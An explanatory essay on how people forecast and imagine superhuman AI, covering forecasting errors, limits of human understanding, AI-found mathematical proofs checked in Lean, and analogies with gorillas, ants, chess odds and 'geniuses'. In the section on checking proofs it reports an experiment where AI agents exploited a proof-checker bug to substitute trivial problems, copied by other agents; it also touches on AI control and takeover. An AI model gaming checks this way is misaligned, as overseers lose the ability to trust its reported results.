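They then argue from the premise that an intelligent system can't know with certainty what it will decide before it has weighed the reasons. If a simple procedure could predict whether the system would do harm, the system could run the procedure on itself and learn what it would decide before deliberating. They conclude that no such procedure exists. They admit that they can't derive their premise from anything more basic, and it seems too strong. People often know before deliberating that they won't make certain decisions. A parent choosing a school can be almost certain that they won't decide to abandon the child, however long the choice takes. Safety might require only predictions of this kind, made with very high confidence rather than certainty.

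### Human motives in machines

We readily imagine a superhuman system's character. The logical reason we can't work out its plan doesn't explain this tendency. In 1944, the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a circle moving around a rectangle. All but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people, who chased, fought or protected one another.

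In 2010, Adam Waytz and colleagues found that people attribute more of a mind to gadgets they believe are unpredictable. In another of their experiments, treating a thing as human made it seem more understandable. Together, these effects could mislead people about superhuman AI. The less they can predict a system, the more they may treat it as a person, and the more confident they may then feel about what it will do. They may expect it to resent its makers, get bored with its work or show mercy, when nothing in its design would lead it to do so.

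Nobody has run these experiments with a vastly superhuman system. Comparisons with humans may also work better for language models, which learn from human writing, than they did for Deep Blue.

### Misjudging exponential growth

In a series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, each number is about 2.7 times the one before. Five steps later, the series reaches about 22,000, far more than most people guess. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue series like this. Often, two thirds of the participants answered with less than a tenth of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth to them beforehand didn't improve their answers.

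Later researchers found the same error outside the laboratory. Victor Stango and Jonathan Zinman reported in 2009 that American households underestimate compound interest, and that those who underestimate it most borrow more and save less. In March 2020, Joris Lammers and colleagues found that Americans thought coronavirus cases were growing linearly. Instructions to avoid the mistake helped in that study, unlike in the 1975 study.

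Experts on AI progress can make this mistake too. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares forecasts from the previous 18 months, including his own, with what happened. He admits he hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%, and had been treating it like a rise from 10% to 12%. The rule that each doubling represents equal progress can hold only for low scores, since a score of 60% can't double.

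Exponential growth bias makes people underestimate growth only while it remains exponential. If progress slows, someone who has learned to expect exponential growth will overestimate future progress. AI capability also has no agreed unit, so it isn't always clear which curve to extend.

### The village idiot and Einstein

*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008) describes another error. People think of the "village idiot" and Einstein as opposite ends of the scale of intelligence, although their brains are nearly the same and the two would be almost indistinguishable on a scale of all possible minds. Someone who makes this mistake will see AI as hopelessly stupid for decades and then expect it to take a long time to get from village idiot to genius. AI could make that progress quickly and continue past Einstein.

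This is an argument rather than an experimental finding, and it relies on the single scale described as doubtful in an earlier section. The width of the human range also depends on the task. A chess program was beating amateurs in tournaments in 1967, but no program beat the world champion in a match until thirty years later. In mathematics, AI seems to have crossed the range much faster. Morris and colleagues thought that the language models of 2023 couldn't do mathematics reliably, but by 2026 AI systems were producing new proofs.

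### Do people underestimate AI?

If these habits matter, their effects should appear in people's forecasts. The best record of such forecasts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people who have been very accurate at predicting world events). The table compares some of the panel's forecasts with outcomes and adds other forecasts that Todd collected.

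| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores 14% on hard programming problems in 2026 | Median expert on the panel | At least 33%, soon after the survey |
| AI has an 80% time horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | Median expert on the panel | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
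| OpenAI and Anthropic together have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a mathematics problem like the Millennium Prize Problems around 2054 | Median AI researcher in December 2024 | OpenAI claimed a solution in September 2026, which awaits validation |

The first row comes from Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, which concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress on benchmarks. The survey ran in November and December 2025 and used LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming tasks. The median expert expected the best score not to reach 33% until the end of 2030, but OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached it shortly after the survey closed. An earlier study by the institute found that experts and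 superforecasters also underestimated progress on three other tests.

The programming result is less dramatic than it looks in percentages because, as a reader noted, the test had only 15 problems. Four earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, two more than the earlier models combined. That is still a large improvement for a single model, but it amounts to only four more problems. The organisers also keep changing the problems, so later scores could be lower, although the score counted for the forecast can't fall below 33%.

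The time horizon forecast is a clearer example. When the panel received the question in April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), METR listed a model with a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed, with more than seven months of the year left.

The same panel's median date for AGI is 2050, assuming that AGI arrives this century. Its errors on benchmarks don't prove that this date is too late, because the definition of AGI is demanding. An AI system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Companies can train a model to do well on a programming test much more easily than they can train one to meet that definition.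 Todd adds that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now.

Forecasts about mathematics are harder to explain away. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Karger, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Todd gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between answering hard questions with known answers and having new ideas. If OpenAI's solution holds up, nearly everyone misjudged how soon this would happen, including people who thought about AI for a living.

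### Imagining too much

Other forecasts were too early, including Good's for the twentieth century and, probably, Musk's for 2025. In 1993, Vinge acknowledged the complaint that AI enthusiasts had been promising greater-than-human intelligence for thirty years. Todd found that the heads of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic, and that what they predicted within six months typically took six to 18 months. During 2025, the median forecast for general AI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, shifted to a date about two years later.

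*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, predicted some developments too early and others too late. Todd reports that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. At 80%, something it placed two years after publication would take two and a half. But it predicted that the leading AI company would have annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic had about $65 billion.

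Forecasters have underestimated progress on many tests, but they have also set several dates for human-level or superhuman AI too early. Both errors can occur together because AI can improve much faster than expected on tasks with clear answers while the remaining tasks turn out to be harder than expected. Having been surprised several times, we have good reason to be less confident, but we can't infer whether progress will next be faster or slower than we expect.

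Forecasting may become an example. According to one summary, superforecasters expected AI to beat them on ForecastBench, a standard test, by 2028, but Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* disputes that summary. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems had probably matched them by July 2026. One experienced forecaster, writing in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), had thought a year earlier that AI wasn't close.

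AI may not be able to forecast much better than people do. A 2010 study co-written by Daniel Reeves found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only about 3% for sports and 6% for film revenues. Reeves suspects that most of the remaining uncertainty is irreducible. *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* responds that sports leagues deliberately keep results unpredictable by using salary caps and drafts to even out the teams, and it puts the chance that AI will far surpass the best human forecasters at about 70%. If Reeves is right, people are imagining an impossible ability when they picture a machine that foresees every election and war.

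## Could an AI have ideas that no human can understand?

An AI could very probably have ideas that no human would understand in practice, because learning them would take longer than a lifetime. Philosophers haven't settled whether it could have ideas that people couldn't understand even with unlimited time, and no experiment comes close to answering that question. In mathematics, though, people can already be confident that a proof is correct before anyone understands it.

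### Finding, checking and grasping

Calling an idea "beyond human understanding" can mean that humans couldn't have found it. This is a weak claim, since hardly anyone who learns calculus at school could have invented it. It can also mean that humans couldn't check the idea. Anyone who knows the rules of chess understands the claim that White can force a win from a certain position, but confirming it may require searching more moves than a person could search in a lifetime. Or it can mean that humans couldn't grasp the idea even with a patient teacher, as a dog can't grasp what a mortgage is.

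Vinge's argument that nobody can predict every move of a stronger player is about whether a weaker player could find those moves on their own. It does not settle whether the stronger player could explain them afterwards.

### The case for limits

In a 1989 paper on consciousness, the philosopher Colin McGinn called a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can't lead it to understand that theory. He thought humans were cognitively closed to the explanation of how brains produce consciousness. In his view, the explanation isn't magical, and a different kind of mind might find it simple.

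The linguist Noam Chomsky similarly distinguishes "problems", which human minds are equipped to solve, from "mysteries", which they are not. A rat can learn many mazes, he says, but not one in which it must turn right at every prime-numbered junction. Human brains are evolved organs too, and Chomsky thinks the same structure that makes some things easy for us to learn must make others impossible. A machine with a different structure might solve some of our mysteries, which would make it superior in quality, not just speed.

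This argument makes it plausible that we have limits, but it can't show where they are. Nobody can give an example of an idea that no human can grasp, because describing the idea fully would require grasping it. McGinn can only point to a question that people haven't answered, and a long failure to answer a question is poor evidence that nobody can. Mathematicians failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem for more than 350 years before Andrew Wiles succeeded.

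### The case that humans can understand anything

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are "universal explainers", who can understand anything that any mind can understand. Part of his case comes from the theory of computation:

1. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, if it has enough time and memory.
2. Every mind is a physical system, so a universal computer could simulate it.
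3. A person with enough paper and patience can carry out every step that a universal computer does.
4. Other minds can therefore differ from ours only in speed and memory, and people can add to both with technology.

Deutsch also thinks a mind that can criticise and improve its own explanations has no natural limit on what it can come to understand. He thinks claiming that we can never understand some parts of the world is no better than believing in the supernatural.

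Deutsch's conclusion doesn't follow from the theory of computation, because carrying out a program isn't the same as understanding it. Someone who worked through a chess engine's search on paper would find an excellent move without knowing why it was good. A laptop is also a universal computer, apart from its limited memory, but it doesn't understand the tax return it calculates. A mind also needs the right program, and Deutsch would have to show that the human program has no gaps in what it can understand. We may not be able to detect such gaps ourselves. People who knew only whole numbers might think their notation was complete because they could write any number they could think of, even though it couldn't express a half.

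People also differ in what they can learn. Some students never understand quantum mechanics, however hard they try. If a mind either is a universal explainer or isn't, then physicists are and these students aren't, unless something else is holding the students back. Deutsch's defenders can answer that the students lack time, interest or memory, and that writing and tools extend memory. Few people can multiply two six-digit numbers in their heads, but most can do it on paper.

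This reply works well for multiplication but less well for insight. Someone with notes on 500 facts can still think about only a few of them at once, and may never think about the two that explain each other at the same time. People partly overcome this limit by packing many details into one concept, as when an experienced chess player sees a castled king where a beginner sees a king, a rook and three pawns. But people differ in how well they form such concepts, and taking more notes doesn't help someone who can't form them.

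Deutsch could still be right, since nobody has found a clear gap in what humans can understand. But we might not notice such a gap if there were one.

### A thousand years of reading

Suppose an AI system produces an argument that is 10 million pages long. Someone who reads 40 pages a day, 250 days a year, reads 10,000 pages a year and would need a thousand years to finish. A mind that read a thousand times faster would finish in a year. In a 40-year career, the human would read 4% of the argument. In principle, a human could understand the whole argument given enough time, but in practice no one lives long enough to read it.

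A thousand people could divide up the pages and also finish in a year, but each would read only a thousandth of the argument. If each summarised their share in ten pages, one person could read all the summaries in another year. That person would understand the argument roughly as the head of a large engineering project understands the project, relying on others for the details. This works only if the parts make sense separately. If a step on page nine million depends on small details scattered through the rest, the summaries will probably omit those details.

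Someone might also find a much shorter argument for the same conclusion, but there isn't always one. In any formal system strong enough for arithmetic, some short statements have only enormously long proofs. Suppose instead that every provable statement had a proof shorter than some limit that a computer could calculate from the statement's length. A computer could then decide whether any statement was provable by trying every proof up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no computer can do this for all statements.

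### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested whether experts can learn a machine's ideas. They looked for concepts in the chess engine AlphaZero that human players don't use. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, so its ideas needn't resemble ours.

The researchers examined the numbers inside AlphaZero's neural network as it considered positions, and looked for patterns that went with its choice of plan. They treated each pattern as a possible concept, and kept it only if it contained information present in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, and if another AI system could learn it from examples. They then turned positions that illustrated the remaining concepts into puzzles.

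Four grandmasters took part, one rated between 2600 and 2700 and three between 2700 and 2800. Each first attempted four puzzles on each of three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The paper gives percentages, from which we can work out how many puzzles each player solved.

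| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 6 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 52 | 21 |

The grandmasters' comments suggest that they weren't just copying moves. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated it to that square. The pawn move weakened Black's king, which made a later queen sacrifice possible. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster called the idea clever and explained what the pawn move had changed.

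The evidence is thin. The fourth player solved only one more puzzle than before, and no comparison group practised without AlphaZero's analysis. The new puzzles may also have been easier. However, the scores may understate what the players learned, since they often mentioned AlphaZero's move and then chose another. More importantly, Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that another AI system could learn, so they probably discarded the hardest ones before any human saw them. The study suggests that people can learn some ideas that human players had missed, but it couldn't have found an idea that nobody can learn.

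### The mathematics of 2026

In 2026, AI systems began to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for generations. One was the Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations of fluid motion allow a smoothly flowing fluid to reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that they do, written in ordinary mathematical prose and in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, about 10,000 AI agents working at once reached a solution in 88 hours and needed another 17 for the Lean version.

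OpenAI's proof lets a smooth external force act on the fluid, which OpenAI says the official version of the problem allows. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists this result among the theorems with formal proofs. That listing is weaker evidence than an independent audit of OpenAI's files would be, and no outside group seems to have published one.

In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, about 45% of them with Lean code. In the Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard warns that AI-written Lean code needs several tests before people can rely on it, and that nobody had yet run them systematically on this batch. Three of the papers without Lean code have already been retracted because of a sign error.

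Mathematicians have checked a proof of the Riemann hypothesis much more thoroughly. The hypothesis, which concerns how irregularly prime numbers are spread along the number line, had been open since 1859. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line proof in Lean that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT also checked all 175,187 of its modules, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

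The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for solving each of these problems, still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Under its rules, a proof must be published, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the institute's president, who says the rules come from "a pre-AI era" and hasn't decided whether Alpöge should get the prize.

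Also on 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University released a stronger Navier–Stokes result, in which no external force acts on the fluid. Nobody outside their team had checked it when the Hindustan Times published *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

Humans may have been capable of finding all of these proofs. Alpöge chose the approach to the Riemann hypothesis himself, though he says Claude "far outpaced" him later. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that months earlier, Alessandro Maria Masullo had shown other mathematicians a proof he wrote without AI. They are still working through his 900-page draft. If it is correct, a human also found a proof, possibly first.

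### How to check a proof that nobody understands

People had trouble checking very long proofs even before AI wrote any. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no way of stacking equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. According to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, after four years the 12 referees would say only that they were "99% sure" the proof was right. Hales started a project to check it by computer, which took until 2014.

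Lean makes checking possible by breaking an argument into tiny steps. If a proof has established A and "if A, then B", the next line can state B. Anyone can confirm that this step follows the rules without knowing what A and B mean, and a computer can do the same for millions of steps. One independent checking program took 28 minutes to check Alpöge's 17 million lines, while a person who spent one minute on each line, eight hours a day and 250 days a year, would need about 140 years.

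The program could still be checking the wrong thing, so Buzzard proposed four questions, which the Lean and Mathlib communities answered for the Riemann proof:

1. **Is the formal statement the real problem?** Experts had already vetted Mathlib's version of the hypothesis.
2. **Does the code run without errors?** Dozens of people ran it and got the same result.
3. **Does it prove that exact statement?** Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge hadn't proved something easier.
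4. **Could it exploit a flaw in the checker?** Several checkers accepted the proof. Two of these come with formal proofs that, if standard set theory is sound, they can't accept a false one.

Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that no outsider had confirmed the formal statement, but this conflicts with the communities' account.

The last question matters more when an AI system writes the proof. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers.

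If Lean certifies a proof, people have to understand the statement it proves but not the proof itself. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one line of Lean, and mathematicians know exactly what it means. If an AI system proved a statement that nobody could interpret, Lean could certify that proof too, but we would learn only that one string of symbols follows from others.

Alpöge admits that he isn't yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. Frank Calegari of the University of Chicago defended Alpöge and thought people could now start working to understand the proof.

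This isn't evidence of cognitive closure, because mathematicians have had the proof for only a short time. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already published a draft explaining its methods, and Alpöge expects that most of the argument will turn out to be unnecessary.

Few other fields have anything like Lean, but people can sometimes test an idea without understanding it. Doctors could see that aspirin worked, so they prescribed it for more than 70 years before anyone discovered how. Testing a drug on patients takes much longer than 28 minutes, though, and can harm them if the idea is wrong.

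### The abstraction barrier

AI systems may not form ideas far from ours. Genewein and colleagues discuss a hypothesis from one of them, Alexander Lerchner, that AI faces an "abstraction barrier". Language models take concepts such as force and causality from human writing, but people worked these out from experience over many centuries. Lerchner argues that computation alone can't produce basic new concepts, because only a being that experiences the world can connect symbols to it. If he is right, a model trained on human writing can remember more of our concepts than we can and recombine them faster, but can't get beyond them. Large groups of such models might still outperform us. Their ideas could be like the 10-million-page argument, made of familiar parts but too long for anyone to read.

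Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, but with only the science known before Newton. They think the model is very unlikely to be able to reason its way to general relativity. This is plausible, but no scholar of that time could have done it from a library either, because people needed new measurements as well as new concepts. An AI system that could run experiments might reach the theory too, although no faster than the experiments allowed. If Lerchner is right that the system must also have experiences, running experiments wouldn't be enough.

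AlphaZero is partial evidence against the barrier, since it learned without using human games and seems to have formed concepts that human players lacked. But its programmers gave it the board, the pieces and the rules, so it never had to work out concepts from raw observations of the world.

The Riemann proof could be a better test, at least for mathematics, where new concepts can be developed without physical experiments. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March 2026 that people value such problems partly because they expect a solution to require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. The abstraction barrier will look much less likely if mathematicians find a fundamentally new concept in the parts that Claude supplied, but the hypothesis will survive if they find only a very long combination of known methods. Understanding AI reports that the proof is still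 too long and too rough for anyone to know whether it contains ideas that mathematicians can use elsewhere.

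## What do comparisons with animals, chess engines and geniuses show?

Nobody can describe in detail what a vastly more capable system would do, so people compare it with something they know. These comparisons give good reasons to think that a large advantage in ability can make up for a disadvantage in strength, numbers or resources. They are much less useful for judging how large AI's advantage will be, because the size of the gap depends on which comparison someone chooses. A person has about 2.6 times as many neurons as a gorilla and roughly 340,000 times as many as an ant, so "AI will be to us as we are to animals" could describe very different gaps.

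### Gorillas and ants

In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell asks whether humans could stay in control of machines that are much more intelligent than they are. He calls this the "gorilla problem". Around ten million years ago, the ancestors of today's gorillas also gave rise to the line that led to humans. Gorillas are far stronger than people, but their survival now depends on what people do with the forests they live in. Mountain gorillas have recovered to more than 1,000 because people decided to protect them, a decision in which the gorillas also had no say.

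The comparison with gorillas fails in one respect, because humans design AI. Developers can also test an AI system, change its goals or decide not to produce any more, though imperfectly. The gorillas' ancestors could do none of this with early humans, so humans start from a better position than gorillas did.

Much of human power also comes from culture rather than from individual brains. In 2007, Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The children were about as good as the chimpanzees at tasks involving space, quantities and causes, but much better at learning from others. Modern humans have existed for about 300,000 years and lived without farms or cities for most of that time. A better brain evidently didn't bring control of the planet until people had accumulated a lot of knowledge. This need for accumulated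 knowledge is less of a limit for AI, because an AI system starts with much of what people have written down and can pass on what it learns by copying.

The gap between humans and ants is far larger. People can't give examples of options that no person could think of, but they can easily list options that no ant could think of, so Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* imagines that ants have somehow got humans to do what ants want. In one story, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony, so they breed anteaters on enormous farms and release them next to the ants. The ants couldn't have foreseen this, and nobody could explain an anteater farm to them afterwards. In another, the humans may take only actions that ants would recognise. They can lead an infected ant away from its colony, but they can't use an antifungal drug, and many colonies collapse.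 Giving the humans more freedom would let them use the drug, but it would also risk the farms.

Conitzer admits that the analogy is "very much broken", because humans and ants both evolved, while people build AI. He thinks this doesn't matter for his purpose, since he is asking what successful control would look like, not how to achieve it. Language is a more serious difference. An ant can't follow any explanation, whereas grandmasters learned some of AlphaZero's ideas by studying its analysis. Conitzer answers that nobody can be confident that everything important is within human reach, and notes that people still lack a good intuitive understanding of quantum physics after a century.

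Conitzer also suspects that many researchers who talk about superintelligence have something more modest in mind. One possibility is a system with jagged ability, which might quickly produce and release a deadly organism even if it couldn't develop a truly new scientific theory. He finds this more realistic than a system that is slightly better than people at everything. The comparison with ants would be misleading for either system.

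### Chess without a knight, a rook or a queen

Chess is one of the few fields where we can measure how far skill makes up for missing resources. In a game at odds, the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. Between two grandmasters, an extra knight would normally decide the game. The developers of Leela Chess Zero, a free chess engine, have built versions for odds games, and by December 2025 these had played more than a million games. The table shows some of their results against strong players. A time of 3+2 means the human had three minutes for the whole game plus two seconds for each move.

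| Date | Opponent | Leela played without | Human's time | Leela's wins, draws, losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara, grandmaster | A knight | Fast, mostly 3+2 | 2, 2, 6 |
| 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman, grandmaster | A knight | 15+10 | 14, 2, 2 |
| December 2024 | Awonder Liang, grandmaster | A knight | Fast, mostly 3+2 | 6, 7, 1 |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin, grandmaster | A knight | 60+30 | 1, 5, 2 |
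| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana, then world number two | A knight | 3+2 | 8, 1, 0 |
| May 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best fast players | A knight | 3+2 | 13, 2, 1 |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | A rook | 3+2 | 7, 5, 2 |
| November 2025 | 17 club players and masters in Jerusalem | A rook | 90+30 | 18, 8, 5 |

Being superhuman at ordinary chess wasn't enough to win these games. As Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) explains, Navara comfortably beat a strong regular version of the engine. Nine months later Liang, with almost the same rating, won only one game out of 14, because the developers had switched to a network trained for odds games. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) credits a network of this kind with the win over Lenderman. The specialised versions avoid exchanging pieces and keep the position complicated, so that a person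 is likely to make a mistake eventually.

The human does much better with more time. Benjamin, a former US champion whose rating had fallen to 2473, won his match with an hour for each game. Blass (2025), in *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match*, quotes the final score from Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the project. In the same discussion, Kaufman reported that Caruana, a much stronger player, had scored half a point out of nine in fast games. As a group, players in the world's top 50 had scored 4% in 80 such games before Nakamura's match, according to Kaufman's figures in Guier (2025), *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!*.

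Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) puts the difference between a person's fast and slow play at about 600 rating points, which corresponds to an expected score of about 97% for the stronger side. It also estimates that in slow games a rook is a fair handicap against a player rated 2400, and a knight against one rated 2600. The best players in the world are rated well above 2600, so if the estimate is right, the engine's advantage over them is worth less than a knight when they have time to think, although the engine was moving within seconds.

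Even a winning position can be hard for a person to win. In Jerusalem, no player with an accuracy score below 97%, as measured by another engine, beat the engine, and some players lost with scores above 90%. Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that Nakamura expected to do much better with an extra rook than he had with an extra knight, and was surprised to lose.

The project then tried a larger handicap, in which Leela gave up its queen and the human gave up only a knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) offered $300 to the first titled player to come out ahead over 30 games. Masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games with three minutes plus a second per move, and only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong succeeded, with a total score of 20 to 14. Players who beat the engine needed more than 70 moves on average.

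These results are good evidence that having more resources doesn't guarantee a win against a more skilful opponent. But an engine without its queen still has 15 of its 16 pieces and pawns. An AI system with no body, property or legal rights would be at a much greater disadvantage against a government, and no chess result comes close to testing that.

Chess also differs from the world in ways that could favour either AI or humans. Both players see the whole board, while a general or a hacker has to act on incomplete information, and intelligence can't fully make up for facts that nobody has collected. The rules of chess never change, but in the world people can cut off a data centre's electricity or pass a new law, and a capable system could find options that its opponents hadn't thought of. Chess players take turns, whereas a fast system in the world might act ten times while its opponent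 acts once, though a government can act in thousands of places at once. Leela's developers could improve it over huge numbers of practice games, but nobody can train a system that way on attempts to take over a country.

Chess has had superhuman machines for decades, and Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* offers a "message of hope" from the field. People do still play chess, but they play for its own sake, and a company that needs a contract translated has no such reason to prefer a human.

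### How wide is the human range?

The history of game-playing programs is also evidence about Yudkowsky's claim that the village idiot and Einstein are close together on any scale that includes all possible minds. If he is right, you might expect programs to go quickly from the level of weak human players to that of the best.

Chess programs took decades to go from beginner level to better than any human. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) dates the first beginner-level program, with a rating of about 800, to 1957, and the first program rated above every human to 2006, 49 years later. The early ratings come from a graph with no stated source, and engines' ratings aren't strictly comparable with people's. But even if we stop at Deep Blue's win over Kasparov in 1997, it took 40 years.

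Programs also took decades to get from beginner to expert level in other games. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) finds that they took at least 30 years to get from beginner level to superhuman play, which they reached in 2017. *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (AI Impacts, 2020) gives about 38 years, ending in 1994, when the program Chinook drew six games with the world champion before he withdrew because of illness. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) estimates that programs took about 21 years to get from beginner to high professional level in the video game, which may still be below the level of the best humans.

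AI crossed the human range faster in at least one task outside games. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet image* (2020) reports that programs took over 14 years to classify photographs as well as an untrained person, but only three more to match a trained one. By contrast, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* reports that programs for diagnosing this eye disease from images started just below expert level but took about ten years to reach it.

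*Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse* calls Grace's evidence for slow crossings "overall very convincing", although the blogger who wrote it had used the fast-crossing argument in an earlier introduction to superintelligence.

The chess record is weaker evidence against Yudkowsky than it looks. His claim was about brains, but a chess beginner and a world champion also differ by tens of thousands of hours of practice. The number of years AI takes to cross the human range also depends on how quickly the technology is improving. If the computing power you could buy for a given price doubled every two years, it grew about 24-million-fold in those 49 years. At the tenfold yearly growth in effective compute that Genewein and colleagues assume, the same increase would take a little over seven years. Chess algorithms improved too, so a fair comparison would give a longer time. Even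 if the human range is as wide as the chess record suggests, AI could therefore cross it in other fields within a decade.

### A country of geniuses

Amodei compares powerful AI to brilliant people rather than to a strange kind of mind. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes it as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies. Each copy is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed.

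This image is easier to reason with than a gorilla or an ant, because most people have some idea of what a brilliant chemist does. You can ask which problems more brilliant chemists would help solve and which are held up by something else, and Amodei devotes much of the essay to what would limit the geniuses. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he uses the same image to explain danger. He imagines 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world, and asks what a national security adviser should worry about.

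The word "geniuses" can mislead because real geniuses are often brilliant in one field and unreliable in another. Linus Pauling won two Nobel Prizes and then spent years promoting large doses of vitamin C as a cancer treatment, which didn't work in controlled trials. Amodei assumes that his geniuses are good at most things, but present AI systems are strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that assumption needs evidence.

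The word "country" is also misleading. People in a country catch many of their mistakes by disagreeing with one another, but millions of copies of one system may all make the same mistake and then approve each other's work. The copies also have no families, old age or homeland, so we can't assume that they would have the same goals as a country's citizens. And if AI has ideas that no human could have, comparing it to a million Nobel laureates understates its abilities.

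### A century in a decade

Writers can also avoid describing a strange mind by describing only its effects. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. To illustrate this, they imagine the century from 1925 to 2025 compressed into ten years. The first non-stop flight across the Pacific happens in late 1925, and astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. Scientists discover nuclear fission in 1926 and test an atomic bomb about eight months later, instead of six and a half years.

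The example is powerful because it leaves people's speed unchanged. The 13-day Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted about 31 hours, and President Kennedy would still have needed to sleep. Countries began signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, 23 years after the first nuclear test. If that test had happened in early 1927 and diplomats had worked at their usual pace, the treaty would have been ready in 1950, fifteen years after the compressed decade ended.

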